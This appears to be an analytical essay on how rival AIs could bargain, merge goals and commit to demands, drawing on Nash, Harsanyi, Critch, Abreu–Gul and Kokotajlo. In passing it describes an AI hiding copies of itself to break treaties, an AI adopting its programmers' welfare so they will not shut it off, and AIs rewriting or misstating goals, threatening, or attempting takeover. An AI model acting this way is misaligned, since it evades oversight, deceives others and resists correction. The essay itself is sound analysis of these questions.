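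A jointly built AI could also enforce a trade. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another fictional scenario, three AIs divide outer space, with one getting half and the others a quarter each. They too design a Consensus-1, but it upholds the division while each of the three keeps pursuing its own goal. The stories are evidence only of what their writers find plausible, but the second one points to a gap in the case for merging. If AIs can build a trustworthy successor, they can probably build a trustworthy enforcer too, and then they wouldn't need to merge just to prevent cheating. Merging would still spare them from haggling over each new exchange and hiding things from each other.

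### Software that breaks its promises

Agreements might also be harder to enforce on AIs than on people. A person who breaks a contract has a body, which makes it hard to hide from the police or start again under another name. A program can copy itself to a computer anywhere in the world. It could sign a treaty, break it and carry on elsewhere, or hand over its assets to a merged AI while keeping a hidden copy of itself that still wanted only paperclips.

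Agents can cheat in trades as well as in mergers, but a completed merger may cope with cheating better. If an agent hides a copy of itself but hands over its factories and computers, the copy has little to fight with, while a trader that cheats keeps whatever it was supposed to deliver. *AI 2027* adds that once the new AI runs most of each side's machines, it will search for secret data centres on behalf of both.

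The same appendix considers a side that backs out when the replacement is only 30 per cent complete. It would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own machines that already run the new AI, as well as everything the other side has. That is a strong deterrent, but it is weaker when fewer machines have been replaced. At 1 per cent, a side that backs out has almost all its own machines to fight with, so the partners need some other reason to trust each other when they begin.

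## How merged goals are weighted, and what bargaining remains

Two AIs that trust each other enough to merge still have to agree on how much each one's goals will count. A tough bargainer can get more than half when splitting $100, and it might likewise get more than its share of a merged goal. The stakes are also higher, because the AIs strike this bargain only once.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

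Most proposals for a merger, including Dai's, multiply each AI's utility function by a weight and add up the results. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor summarises it in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*. Suppose a group wants a joint utility function that respects unanimity: if every member thinks x is at least as good as y, the joint function must rank x at least as high as y. If the members and the group all judge gambles by their average utility, the joint function has to take this form:

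U = b + a₁·U₁ + a₂·U₂ + …

Here U₁, U₂ and so on are the members' utility functions, b is any number, and a₁, a₂ and so on are weights that can't be negative.

The theorem leaves the weights open, and they mean nothing until the members agree on units. An AI that assigns 10 points to each paperclip makes the same choices as one that assigns 1, but its goal counts ten times as much in a sum with equal weights. When Miller and colleagues' two makers give "half the weight" to each product, they are implicitly treating one paperclip as equal to one thumbtack.

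### Why 60–40 weights don't produce a 60–40 mix

In Alexander's scenario, if an AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, its goal gets 60 per cent of the weight in the merged goal. If that AI wants paperclips, maximising the weighted sum may not produce a universe that is 60 per cent paperclips.

Suppose there are 100 units of material, and each makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack. The merged AI scores 0.6 for each paperclip and 0.4 for each thumbtack. It gains 0.2 for each unit it switches from thumbtacks to paperclips, so it makes 100 paperclips and scores 60. A 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks would score only 52. With equal weights, every mix scores 50 and the AI has no reason to prefer any of them. No choice of weights makes the 60–40 mix its single best option. Economists call the frontier flat because the efficient outcomes form a straight line on a graph.

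Weights are awkward to use even when the frontier isn't flat. In the earlier example of two resources, each better suited to a different product, a merged AI would make 200 of each product at any paperclip weight between one third and two thirds. The thumbtack AI therefore loses nothing by accepting a 60–40 weighting in favor of paperclips instead of 50–50. But if the paperclip weight is just above two thirds, the merged AI makes no thumbtacks at all.

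One proposed fix is a lottery over weights. The two AIs give the merged AI a 60 per cent chance of caring only about paperclips and a 40 per cent chance of caring only about thumbtacks. On average, it makes 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks. An AI that values its hundredth paperclip as much as its first will find this as good as a guaranteed 60. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, includes the same option in a formal model of two parties who commission a machine, which can draw random numbers at the start and then follow one plan permanently.

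A lottery also works when no mix could satisfy both goals. Suppose each AI scores 1 if its product takes up at least 60 per cent of the material, and 0 otherwise. Any unequal weights would guarantee that one AI succeeds and the other fails. A lottery gives each a chance, which may be better than a war that leaves neither with enough material.

As with Gatlen's lottery, something has to make the loser accept the result. The AIs could hand over their assets before the draw, so that the loser has nothing left to fight with.

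Critch also suggests making a tiny change to the utility functions so that the frontier curves. Suppose each product gradually loses value as the merged AI makes more of it, so that the hundredth item is worth 2 per cent less than the first. Weights of about 50.1 and 49.9 then give 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks without a lottery. But the result is very sensitive to the weights, and at 50.6 to 49.4 the merged AI would go back to making only paperclips.

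### When the partners expect different things

Harsanyi's sum runs into more serious trouble when the partners disagree about the facts, as Dai's two AIs did when they found the alien safe. Critch proves what an efficient joint machine has to do in that case. At each step it should choose the action with the highest value of:

w₁ · P₁ · E₁ + w₂ · P₂ · E₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the parties' starting weights. P₁ is the probability that the first party's original beliefs gave to the machine's observations so far, given the machine's actions. E₁ is the utility the first party would expect from the action under its own beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the second party. The machine never averages the two sets of beliefs, and over time it gives more weight to the party whose beliefs better predicted its observations.

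Suppose two AIs merge with equal weights. The paperclip AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to rain tomorrow, and the thumbtack AI assigns 0.5. If it rains, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or about 64 to 36. If it stays dry, they become proportional to 0.05 and 0.25, or about 17 to 83. The paperclip AI loses more weight if it stays dry than it gains if it rains, because it assigned rain such a high probability.

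The shift comes from efficiency alone, because each AI expects to gain by betting on its own forecast. Neither has to think that good forecasters deserve more. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between its two owners. Each owner values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. One is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and the other is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

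An even split of the cake is worth 20 to each owner. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whichever owner guessed its colour correctly, each is 90% sure of winning and expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights can't follow this plan, because the colour doesn't affect how much either owner values the cake. If one owner's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever the colour. Outside that range, it favours the same owner every time.

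The same rule resolves Dai's puzzle. The merged AI would spend $1 on each AI's guess and use whatever was in the safe for the goals of the AI that guessed right. Each AI expects 2.7 from this, as it would on its own, so the disagreement is no longer a reason to refuse the merger.

But the shifts can add up until one goal has almost no weight. If the AIs gave the same forecasts every day and it rained ten days running, the paperclip AI's weight would grow from 50 to 99.7 per cent. Both AIs would have accepted this risk at the start, but the thumbtack AI might regret it by then. Critch and Russell note that such a contract helps only if the parties are still willing to honour it once they know who has won the bets.

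The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which Critch calls a critical assumption. If one party has evidence that the other lacks, the less informed party should want to learn from it instead of betting against it. Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for such information. The parties would then have one more thing to bargain over before they merge.

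### Bargaining over the weights

These results describe the whole range of efficient mergers but don't determine which one to use. Critch points out that a machine serving one party and ignoring the other is also efficient, though no one would expect two nations to agree to it. The parties have to settle the starting weights by bargaining.

The best-known theory of what they would agree on comes from Nash's 1950 paper. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities the two agents get from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ the utilities they get if there isn't one. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of their gains:

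(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The deal must be efficient, must treat agents in identical positions alike, must not depend on the units of utility, and must not change when options the agents wouldn't have chosen disappear. The condition about units removes the problem with Harsanyi's weights, because multiplying one agent's utility by ten multiplies every product by ten and doesn't change which deal is best.

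Nash's solution favours some kinds of goals over others. Suppose two agents divide a prize. The first gets a share x, with utility xᵃ, and the second gets 1 − x, with utility (1 − x)ᵇ. Both get 0 if they fail to agree. Nash's solution maximises the product of their utilities, which gives the first agent a/(a + b) of the prize. The agent with the larger exponent therefore gets more, and equal exponents give an even split. An exponent below 1 means that each extra bit of the prize is worth less than the one before. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, works through an example that reduces to exponents of 1/2 and 1, in which the agents get one third and two thirds.

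An agent with an exponent of 1/2 is cautious, like the one that preferred a guaranteed $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Holding out for a larger share is also a gamble, and the cautious agent has less to gain from it. When it bargains over $100 with an agent that values every dollar equally, it ends up with about $33.

The cautious agent gets this smaller share even though its goal has the larger weight. If each agent's utility runs from 0 to 1, a merged AI would have to weight the two goals at about 54 to 46 in the cautious agent's favour to produce the same split. An agent with the larger weight in a merger might therefore have done badly, so it should bargain over the outcome rather than its weight.

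The power to do harm matters as well. Suppose two agents that value every dollar equally divide $100, and the disagreement outcome leaves them with d₁ and d₂ dollars. Nash's solution gives the first agent:

(100 + d₁ − d₂)/2

If the first agent could get $30 elsewhere and the second nothing, the first gets $65. It also gets $65 if it has no alternative but can make the second agent lose $30 when talks fail. If carrying out this threat would cost the first agent $10, it still gets $60. A threat helps the agent making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other agent more.

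Since the share depends on d₁ − d₂, each agent should plan for a breakdown by making that difference as favourable to itself as it can. The sequel to Diffractor's post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, describes a family of bargaining rules that work this way, with payoffs that come from imagined contests in which each side tries to maximise its own utility minus its opponent's. The post looks for rules under which threats are worth less.

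Nash's solution also implies that an AI's weight should match its chance of winning a war only if war would destroy nothing. Suppose the AIs are again dividing 100 units of material, and the paperclip AI would win a war with a probability of 60 per cent. If war destroyed nothing, the two would expect 60 and 40 units from fighting, and the paperclip AI would get 60 in the deal. But in that case they would have little reason to avoid war. If war destroyed a third of the material, they would expect 40 and about 27, and the paperclip AI would get about 57. If war destroyed everything, it would get 50. The weaker AI therefore gets a better deal when war would be more destructive, which gives it a reason to make war more destructive.

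A fixed demand is as useful in negotiating a merger as it was in dividing money, because it can still win the tougher bargainer better terms. If the paperclip AI has made itself unable to accept less than 80 per cent, the thumbtack AI can merge on those terms or fight.

### Reshaping a goal before the merger

If the shape of a goal affects its share, an agent has a reason to misstate its goal. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, summarises earlier findings by economists. Suppose everyone knows that both agents want more of a single good, and each can lie only about how quickly it comes to value extra units less. Under Nash's solution, an agent does best by claiming to value every unit equally, whatever the other claims. Both therefore make this claim and split the good evenly. In Gómez's example, lying raises the cautious agent's share from a third to half.

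This result depends on a rule that agents may not claim to enjoy risk. Gómez drops the rule and lets a coin toss decide who takes everything when the claims are incompatible. With the same true goals as before, the cautious agent can then end up with anywhere from a quarter to a half. Each of these splits is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its claim alone. An agent that can commit to its claim first gets the end of the range it prefers. In some other equilibria, both agents ask for too much and the coin toss decides. If incompatible claims left both with nothing, the range would widen to include every possible split, as it does when two people each demand a share of $100.

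Lying doesn't always do much damage. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) shows that when agents bargain over several goods and can lie about which ones they want, the lies can cancel out. One possible equilibrium is the division that a competitive market would produce if both agents started with equal budgets. For the paperclip and thumbtack AIs with their two resources, this would mean 200 of each product, the same as an honest merger with equal weights. But Kıbrıs warns that other equilibria may be inefficient.

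In *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a short proof that no efficient bargaining rule, including Nash's, always rewards honesty if it also treats agents in identical positions alike. The proof uses two bargaining problems that lies can make look the same.

In one example, the best deal gives both agents 0.95, and each would get 1 if it took everything. The second agent falsely claims that the shared deal is worth only 0.4 to it. If the rule then gives the second agent some chance of taking everything, that agent gains by lying. To prevent this, the rule must either choose the shared deal with certainty or give the first agent some chance of taking everything.

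In the other problem, the best even-handed deal gives both agents 0.55. Another deal gives the first agent 0.6 and the second 0.4, but the first agent falsely claims that this deal is worth 0.95 to it. One more lie of this kind makes the problem look identical to the previous one, so the rule must treat both the same way. The first agent then gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55. Therefore, a rule that keeps the second agent from gaining by lying in the previous problem lets the first agent gain by lying in this one.

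*Lying in negotiations*, also by Armstrong, shows how much a liar can gain against an honest agent whose goal it knows. The liar works out what kind of agent would lead the rule to choose the liar's favourite outcome, then pretends to be that agent. If it wants $75 out of $100 and has nothing to fall back on, it can claim that walking away is worth $50 to it, and Nash's solution will give it (100 + 50)/2 = $75. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) argues that setting the disagreement outcome from outside doesn't solve the problem either.

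Armstrong finds one kind of rule that gives agents no reason to lie, which is to pick an agent at random and let it decide everything. An agent that lied about its favourite outcome might be picked and get the outcome it named instead. But this kind of rule usually wastes the gains from cooperation. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs would each have an even chance of making 300 of their product, for an average of 150 instead of the 200 that each gets from merging. The lottery over weights is a rule of the same kind. It wastes nothing when the frontier is flat, although the AIs still have to bargain over the odds.

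Armstrong also suggests inspecting the opponent's code to learn what it really wants. This would catch a lie, but it wouldn't stop an AI from rewriting its goal to make its claim true. Before merging, the cautious AI could make itself value every unit equally. It would then get half of the prize instead of a third, which is better by its original goal.

Changing the goal has a drawback that lying about it doesn't, because the merged AI would go on pursuing the altered goal. Offered a choice between 40 more paperclips for certain and an even chance of 100, it would take the gamble, even though by the cautious AI's original goal the certain 40 is worth about 6.3 and the gamble only 5. The more a merged AI's future depends on risky choices, the less the original AI should want to distort its goal.

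This matters for a current proposal to train AIs to be risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that companies should train their AIs to value each extra unit of money or computing power less, so that an AI would take a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. A fairly small offer could then persuade such an AI to cooperate instead of attempting a takeover. Nash's solution gives this kind of agent a smaller share, which is partly what the proposal intends, but the AI would therefore gain by changing the shape of its goal before it bargained, if it could.

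### Counting only the original goals

Some people in online discussions of AI mergers have proposed that the partners bargain with a rewritten AI as if it still had its earlier goal. The cautious AI would again get a third, so it would have no reason to rewrite itself.

This could deter an AI that hasn't yet changed. But an AI that has already turned itself into an "eighty percent" agent will refuse the $50 it would have earned with its old goal, and both sides will get nothing. To keep to the rule, the partner must be as stubborn as the AI, so the proposal itself relies on a fixed demand. The other side must see that demand before committing itself, as with the signs on Schelling's trucks.

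It is also unclear how far back to look. A company that expects its AI to bargain could train it from the start to be bold, or to hate small shares. The AI would never have changed its goal, but the company would still have chosen that goal to gain an advantage in bargaining. Looking past the AI to the company's own goals would remove this advantage, but the merger would then combine the companies' goals, not the AIs'.

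Some changes an AI has already made to its goal should also count when a later merger is weighted. Miller and colleagues' paperclip maker adopted its programmers' welfare as half of its goal so that they wouldn't switch it off. If a later partner weighted only the original goal, the merged goal would include paperclips but leave out the programmers' welfare. Programmers who foresaw this would have less reason to trust the AI's promise to care about them. A workable rule would have to distinguish changes made to win a larger share from changes made to keep a promise, and an AI could have both motives at once.

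Another proposal is to work out in advance how each agent would want to reshape its goal, and give everyone the resulting outcome without their having to reshape anything. If agents can only exaggerate how much they value extra units of a single good, this splits the good evenly. But Gómez allows a wider range of goals, which makes many outcomes possible, and the agents would have to bargain over which to use. None of these proposals affects the share that an agent gets from its power to do harm.

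### What engineers have done with trained networks

Engineers have been combining trained AI models for several years, sometimes with the same mathematics. A developer might want a language model to be both helpful and brief, and write a reward for each, a score that the model is trained to raise. Users want different balances between the two, and training a separate model for every balance would be expensive. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed training one model per reward and then averaging the numbers inside them, so a user who wanted a 60–40 balance would get a 60–40 average. In the paper's experiments, this gave efficient trade-offs on a variety of large tasks without retraining.

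The work on mixture-trained merging found that models that each learned from a single reward don't combine well. *Merge and Guide* (2025) also trains each model on a mixture of rewards. If one model trains on an 80–20 mixture and another on a 20–80 mixture, the developer can get a 60–40 balance by weighting the first model by two thirds and the second by one third. *OrthAlign* (2025) instead aims to keep what a model learns for one objective from interfering with what it learns for another.

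Newer methods rely less on a simple average. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) combines signals from specialised parts of a network in proportions that vary with the context and from layer to layer. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains a single model that takes the user's weights as input and adjusts its answers to match.

This work is still very different from a negotiated merger. The models usually belong to one developer, and the user sets the weights, as *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes. No model can refuse to take part, so there is no disagreement outcome and nothing to bargain over. The user can also change the weights for the next question, while rival AIs would merge permanently.

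*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) uses Nash's bargaining solution to combine specialised parts of a single network. Its "players" are lists of numbers that record how each part differs from a shared base, so they have no preferences and can't walk away from a deal. The paper is therefore less relevant to bargaining between agents than it sounds.

Rival AIs might each have to train partly on the other's goal before their networks could be combined well. In that case, they would need to agree on how to weight the two goals, and trust each other to train on that mixture, while each still had its own resources and could back out.

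## What happens when two unyielding agents meet

When two "eighty percent" agents try to split $100, each refuses anything below $80, so both get nothing. Splitting it $50 each would have been better for both by their original goals.

The two agents wouldn't undo the mistake even if they could still edit themselves. Under its current goal, each agent values $50 at −950 and no deal at 0, so it would refuse to change back even if the other offered to do so simultaneously. Tossing a coin for the whole $100 wouldn't help either, because winning is worth 100 and losing is worth −1,000, which averages −450.

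Two agents that each need $80 for a machine, and have no use for a smaller sum, are in a better position. They would agree to toss the coin, since an even chance of a machine is better than none. An agent that gives itself a fixed demand should therefore be careful how it does so, because hating bad deals rules out lotteries that an agent simply needing $80 would accept.

### When either side might be bluffing

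Agents are seldom certain that they face an unyielding demand. Myerson showed that if only one of two patient agents might be obstinate, that agent can get nearly everything it asks for. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) worked out what happens when both might be obstinate.

In this model, each agent is either obstinate or flexible, and only that agent knows which. A flexible agent wants as much as it can get, as soon as possible, but it can imitate an obstinate one by making the same demand. If the two demands add up to more than the whole, each agent waits for the other to give in and accept what is left.

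Abreu and Gul prove that other bargaining procedures turn into this one once both sides can make offers often enough. An agent that softens its demand reveals that it is flexible. The other side might still be obstinate, so the flexible agent is now in the weak position Myerson described and does no better than if it had given in completely.

Suppose agents i and j demand the shares αi and αj, and waiting costs agent i a fraction ri of the value per year. After the first moment, agent j gives in at a constant rate:

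λj = ri(1 − αj)/(αi + αj − 1)

The numerator is what agent i loses each year by not taking the share that j has left for it, and the denominator is what i gains if j gives in first. When j gives in at this rate, i's expected gain from waiting equals its loss, so i doesn't mind whether it waits or gives in. Agent i would give in at once if j gave in less often, and would always wait if j gave in more often, which would leave j no reason to hold out.

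Only flexible agents ever give in, so the longer an agent holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. Abreu and Gul show that both agents must become certain that the other is obstinate at the same time. If one flexible agent became certain first, it would give in at that moment. Its opponent would foresee this and refuse to give in just beforehand, which contradicts the constant rate at which agents give in. An agent that would otherwise take longer to convince its opponent must therefore sometimes give in at the very start. If it doesn't give in then, its opponent thinks it more likely to be obstinate.

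If both agents demand 0.6 of the total, discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a year, and each have a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate, then each gives in at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 a year. On average they wait about two and a half years, and the contest can last 23 years before only obstinate agents are left. Because the two are in identical positions, neither has to give in at the start. A flexible agent does no better by waiting than by giving in immediately, so it can expect only 0.4, compared with 0.5 from an even split. Together, the two lose a fifth of the value to delay.

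If both agents demanded 0.8, each could expect only 0.2, and together they would lose three fifths of the total. The chance that both are really obstinate is only 1 in 10,000, so almost all of the loss comes from flexible agents pretending to be obstinate.

### Why the smaller demand is stronger

If one agent instead demands 0.55 and the other 0.65, their demands still overlap by 0.2. But the agent demanding less now gives in at a rate of 0.1 × 0.45/0.2 = 0.225 a year, and the one demanding more at 0.1 × 0.35/0.2 = 0.175.

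It may seem odd that the modest agent gives in faster, but this is the source of its strength. The greedy agent is turning down 0.45, which is a lot to leave on the table, so it will go on waiting only if a concession is fairly likely. When no concession comes, it learns more than its opponent does. The modest agent would take about 20 years to convince the other that it was obstinate, against 26 for the greedy agent. To make up the difference, the greedy agent has to give in at once with a probability of:

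1 − 0.01^(1 − 0.175/0.225) ≈ 0.64

The modest agent can therefore expect 0.64 × 0.55 + 0.36 × 0.35, or about 0.48, which is more than the greedy agent's 0.45. Together they waste about 7 per cent of the value, compared with 20 per cent when both demanded 0.6.

Moderation matters more when real obstinacy is rarer. If each agent has only a one in a million chance of being obstinate, the greedier one gives in at once about 95 per cent of the time. To remove this disadvantage, it would have to be about 22 times as likely as its opponent to be obstinate. When the chance of obstinacy is around 1 per cent, being less than three times as likely is enough. Abreu and Gul show that when agents can choose from a wide range of demands and obstinacy becomes extremely rare on both sides, delay disappears and the shares depend only on patience. Equally patient agents each get half, as they would have if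 everyone had known they were flexible.

An agent that is better at binding itself to a demand still has an advantage. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a variant by Shinsuke Kambe in which both agents start out flexible, but each one's demand may become binding once made. They then choose demands that add up to exactly the amount being divided, and agree immediately. If they are equally patient, an agent whose demand has a 10 per cent chance of becoming binding gets two thirds, and an opponent with a 1 per cent chance gets one third. The first agent would gain nothing by asking for more than two thirds.

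The obstinate agents in these models can be rational. In a 2019 model by Deepal Basak, they get negative utility from any share below a certain size, like the "eighty percent" agent. Agents with a lower limit pretend to have a higher one until they give in, which leads to the same contest.

Pretending to be obstinate doesn't work when each side could get more elsewhere than an obstinate opponent would offer, because an opponent who believes the bluff will leave. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found that flexible agents in this position stop bluffing and immediately agree on the terms they would have reached if both were known to be flexible.

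Two agents that are stuck might also call in a mediator. In another model that Fanning and Wolitzky summarise, a mediator asks each side privately whether it would accept a compromise and announces the deal only if both say yes. But the mediator must sometimes stay silent even when both say yes. Otherwise, an agent that said yes and heard nothing would know that the other had refused and would probably give in, so flexible agents would have a reason to say no.

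All of these predictions require each side to anticipate the other's strategy correctly. Wolitzky dropped that assumption and found that an agent can guarantee itself a share of 1/(1 − ln z) against a flexible opponent if it announces its demands in advance and has a probability z of being unable to depart from them. If z is 1 per cent, the guaranteed share is about 18 per cent of the total, which is substantial for so small a chance but far below half.

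### Committing before looking

When agents can read each other's goals, bluffing fails and whichever commits first has the advantage. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this advantage could push AIs to commit much too early.

Kokotajlo describes agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Unless its reputation is at stake, such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. When two of these agents play, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins.

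Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knows about the other when it decides, not on which decides earlier. If an AI learns that a rival has made an unbreakable commitment, it can only choose its best response. If it commits before finding out, the rival may have to adapt instead. Each AI therefore has a reason to commit before it knows much about the other, and if both do, their commitments may be incompatible.

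In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory for a little while and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks demanding more than Nash's solution allows is bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which instead gives each side the same fraction of the highest utility it could have got. Many years later they meet, find that they disagree about what is reasonable, and go to war.

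The two standards can be close. The cautious agent that gets about $33 out of $100 under Nash's solution would get about $38 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If each agent adopts the rule that suits it better, the cautious one insists on $38 and the other on $67. Their demands exceed the $100 by only $5, but if neither agent can lower its demand, they lose the whole amount.

Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent AI might fail to foresee this and choose a better commitment, because it faces pressure to commit early, before it has had time to become wise. He has a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to do it.

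People also make serious threats fairly rarely, and seldom carry them out. But Kokotajlo thinks AIs may find this easier, since they might only have to change their code. An AI's victims may also find it hard to hit back, and if the AI doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents, it has less reason to worry about looking weak or cruel. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and his examples are imaginary. He mainly argues that the stakes are high enough to justify working on the problem.

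A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that a superintelligent AI wouldn't need to rush to commit. It has to commit before it looks at its rival's commitment, but it can choose when to look. It could think for as long as it liked without examining the rival at all, then commit. If the rival did the same, neither could gain by making itself immovable, because the other wouldn't find out in time. Each would have to guess a demand compatible with the other's, and about half would be a natural choice.

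The guesses might still overlap slightly, so the post suggests penalties that grow with the overlap. Suppose each AI commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. At first they take 50 per cent each. Each then destroys whatever the other has above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51. As the shares shrink, the second penalty grows, but the process settles when each has 47 per cent, so they waste 6 per cent of the pie instead of all of it.

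The second penalty is there to discourage greed. Without it, an AI could demand 70 per cent at no risk. If the other AI wanted only 30 per cent, the first would get the full 70, and if not, it would still get 49.

Graded penalties help only if the guesses are close. If both agents demanded 60 per cent and followed the same rule, each would end up with 20 per cent. If each demanded two thirds or more, they would destroy the whole pie, so two agents that each wanted 80 per cent would be no better off than before.

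Within days, the post's writer reported a potentially fatal flaw. An AI might gain by adding an exception to its commitment, under which it gives in to any agent that made itself immovable without knowing about the exception. The exception seems to do no harm, because it can't have encouraged an agent that didn't know about it. But if AIs reason this way, an agent that rushes to make itself immovable without thinking about them will get what it wants, so agents again have a reason to race to commit first. The writer also became less sure that an AI could avoid looking at a rival's commitments, since merely imagining the rival accurately might let those commitments influence it. This leaves the narrower claim that two AIs can keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

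### Refusing some of the time

In the comments on that post, another reader suggests that immovable agents don't have to win. If an agent turns itself into a rock with a demand painted on it, refusing the demand can't affect the rock but does make turning into a rock less worthwhile.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes a policy based on this idea, which it takes from a work of fiction by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent first works out what would be a fair share for the other side. If the other side demands more, the agent accepts just rarely enough that the demand doesn't pay:

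probability of accepting < fair share/share demanded

For a demand of $80 out of $100, with $50 as the fair share, the limit is 50/80, or 62.5 per cent. If the agent accepts 62 per cent of the time, the demand earns an average of $49.60, slightly less than asking for $50. This limit is also the break-even point for an agent that changed its goal without knowing whether anyone would notice.

The agent that uses this policy gets about $12.40 on average when it faces an $80 demand. It would get nothing if it always refused. If it always accepted, it would get $20 each time, but everyone who knew this would demand at least $80.

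The less a demand exceeds the fair share, the less often the policy refuses it. If the two AIs with different standards of fairness followed the policy, the cautious one, which thinks $62 is fair for the other, would accept a demand for $67 just under 93 per cent of the time, so they would lose the deal occasionally instead of always. An agent following the policy can also give in to most threats when refusal would be disastrous. In one version of chicken, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves, compared with 2 from a fair arrangement, and both get −100 in a crash. The other driver can swerve 97 per cent of the time and still make refusing to swerve unprofitable.

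But the agent needs a commitment of its own to do this, because an agent that considers only the current offer will always take the remaining $20. The post assumes that agents choose the best general policy and then follow it. A commenter recalls Yudkowsky saying that nobody had yet worked out a formal theory that would imply this behaviour.

Other commenters point out that the agent making the demand can also commit in advance. If it has already bound itself to demand $80 whatever happens, refusing 38 per cent of the time costs the responder $7.60 on average and doesn't change the demand. The refusals are worthwhile only if they discourage agents from binding themselves in the first place, so those agents have to foresee them. Each side would like to be the one whose behaviour doesn't depend on the other's, and the policy doesn't determine which side that will be.

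An unyielding agent must also decide what counts as a threat. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that has rolled into the road, since refusing to swerve can't deter boulders. This gives other agents a reason to pose as boulders or to send one. Companies do something similar when they leave complaints to customer service staff who have no authority to negotiate. According to the post, an agent should give way to natural boulders and not to those sent to make it swerve, but this works only if the agent can tell them apart.

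A refusal must also be final. Suppose an agent refuses an $80 demand 38 per cent of the time, but then accepts an even split if the other side comes back with one. By demanding $80 first, the other side earns an average of 0.62 × 80 + 0.38 × 50, or $68.60, compared with $50 if it proposes an even split from the start. The agent can prevent this by never reopening talks, but sometimes the other side has an honest reason to return, such as having tried its alternative and found it worth less than expected. The agent often can't tell an honest return from a bargaining tactic, so it will either lose some good deals or leave itself open to exploitation.

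### Stubbornness in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model on people. Two bargainers stated their demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, neither could change them, and the two waited until one gave in. In some sessions, subjects didn't know whether their opponent was another person or a computer that never gave in. In the control sessions, every opponent was a person.

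Subjects who might be facing a computer made the computer's demand more often than those in the control sessions, so they did understand the benefit of imitating it. Others opened by asking only for what the computer's demand would leave them. But subjects made aggressive demands more often than the model predicts and took longer to settle. Fanning and Wolitzky add that many people still asked for an even split.

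These results support the theory's account of bluffing more than its account of moderation. In the model, greedy agents often give in at the start, which limits the losses. People seem to be worse at giving in early, so a habit of stubborn bargaining may harm them more than the model predicts.

Fanning and Wolitzky report another experiment, which tested Compte and Jehiel's prediction by giving subjects an alternative to the deal. The subjects imitated aggressive computers less often, as expected, but they wasted just as much overall because they walked away too readily.

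Experiments also show that different ideas of fairness can make agreement harder. In 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs of subjects divide the chances of winning a prize. When both could win the same amount, they always split the chances equally. When the prize was worth three times as much to one of them, some pairs still chose equal chances, while others gave 75 per cent to the subject with the smaller prize so that both could expect the same amount of money. Pairs tended to agree close to the deadline, and some never agreed. As in Kokotajlo's example, the conflict was between two reasonable standards, but these subjects could have backed down at any time.

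### Tough and friendly AI negotiators

The largest test of toughness between AI agents is a competition led from MIT, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). In it, 278 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then negotiated with one another 180,098 times. Two scenarios were about the price of a table or a chair. The other two, an employment contract and a rental contract, covered several issues, so both agents could gain by trading concessions. A language model rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, such as being friendly and sympathetic, and for dominance, such as being firm and assertive.

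Warmer agents reached more deals in all four scenarios. According to the paper's text, dominance increases the risk of failure, but the statistical tables show that it had no significant effect on the chance of a deal in any scenario. The evidence for the claim is indirect. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal.

If failed negotiations count as zero, dominance significantly increased the value an agent claimed only in the chair sale. There, an agent with a dominance score 50 points higher claimed about 3 more units, roughly a tenth of the usual spread between results. Among chair negotiations that ended in a deal, the advantage rose to about 4 units. Dominant agents also claimed slightly more value in the employment deals they made, but not in the rental or table deals. In both contract scenarios, their deals produced slightly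 less value for the two sides combined.

Warmth had the opposite pattern. In Vaccaro and colleagues' rental negotiations, an agent that scored 50 points higher for warmth earned about 226 more points on average, but about 90 fewer in negotiations that ended in a deal. Warmer agents accepted somewhat worse terms but more than made up for it by reaching a deal more often.

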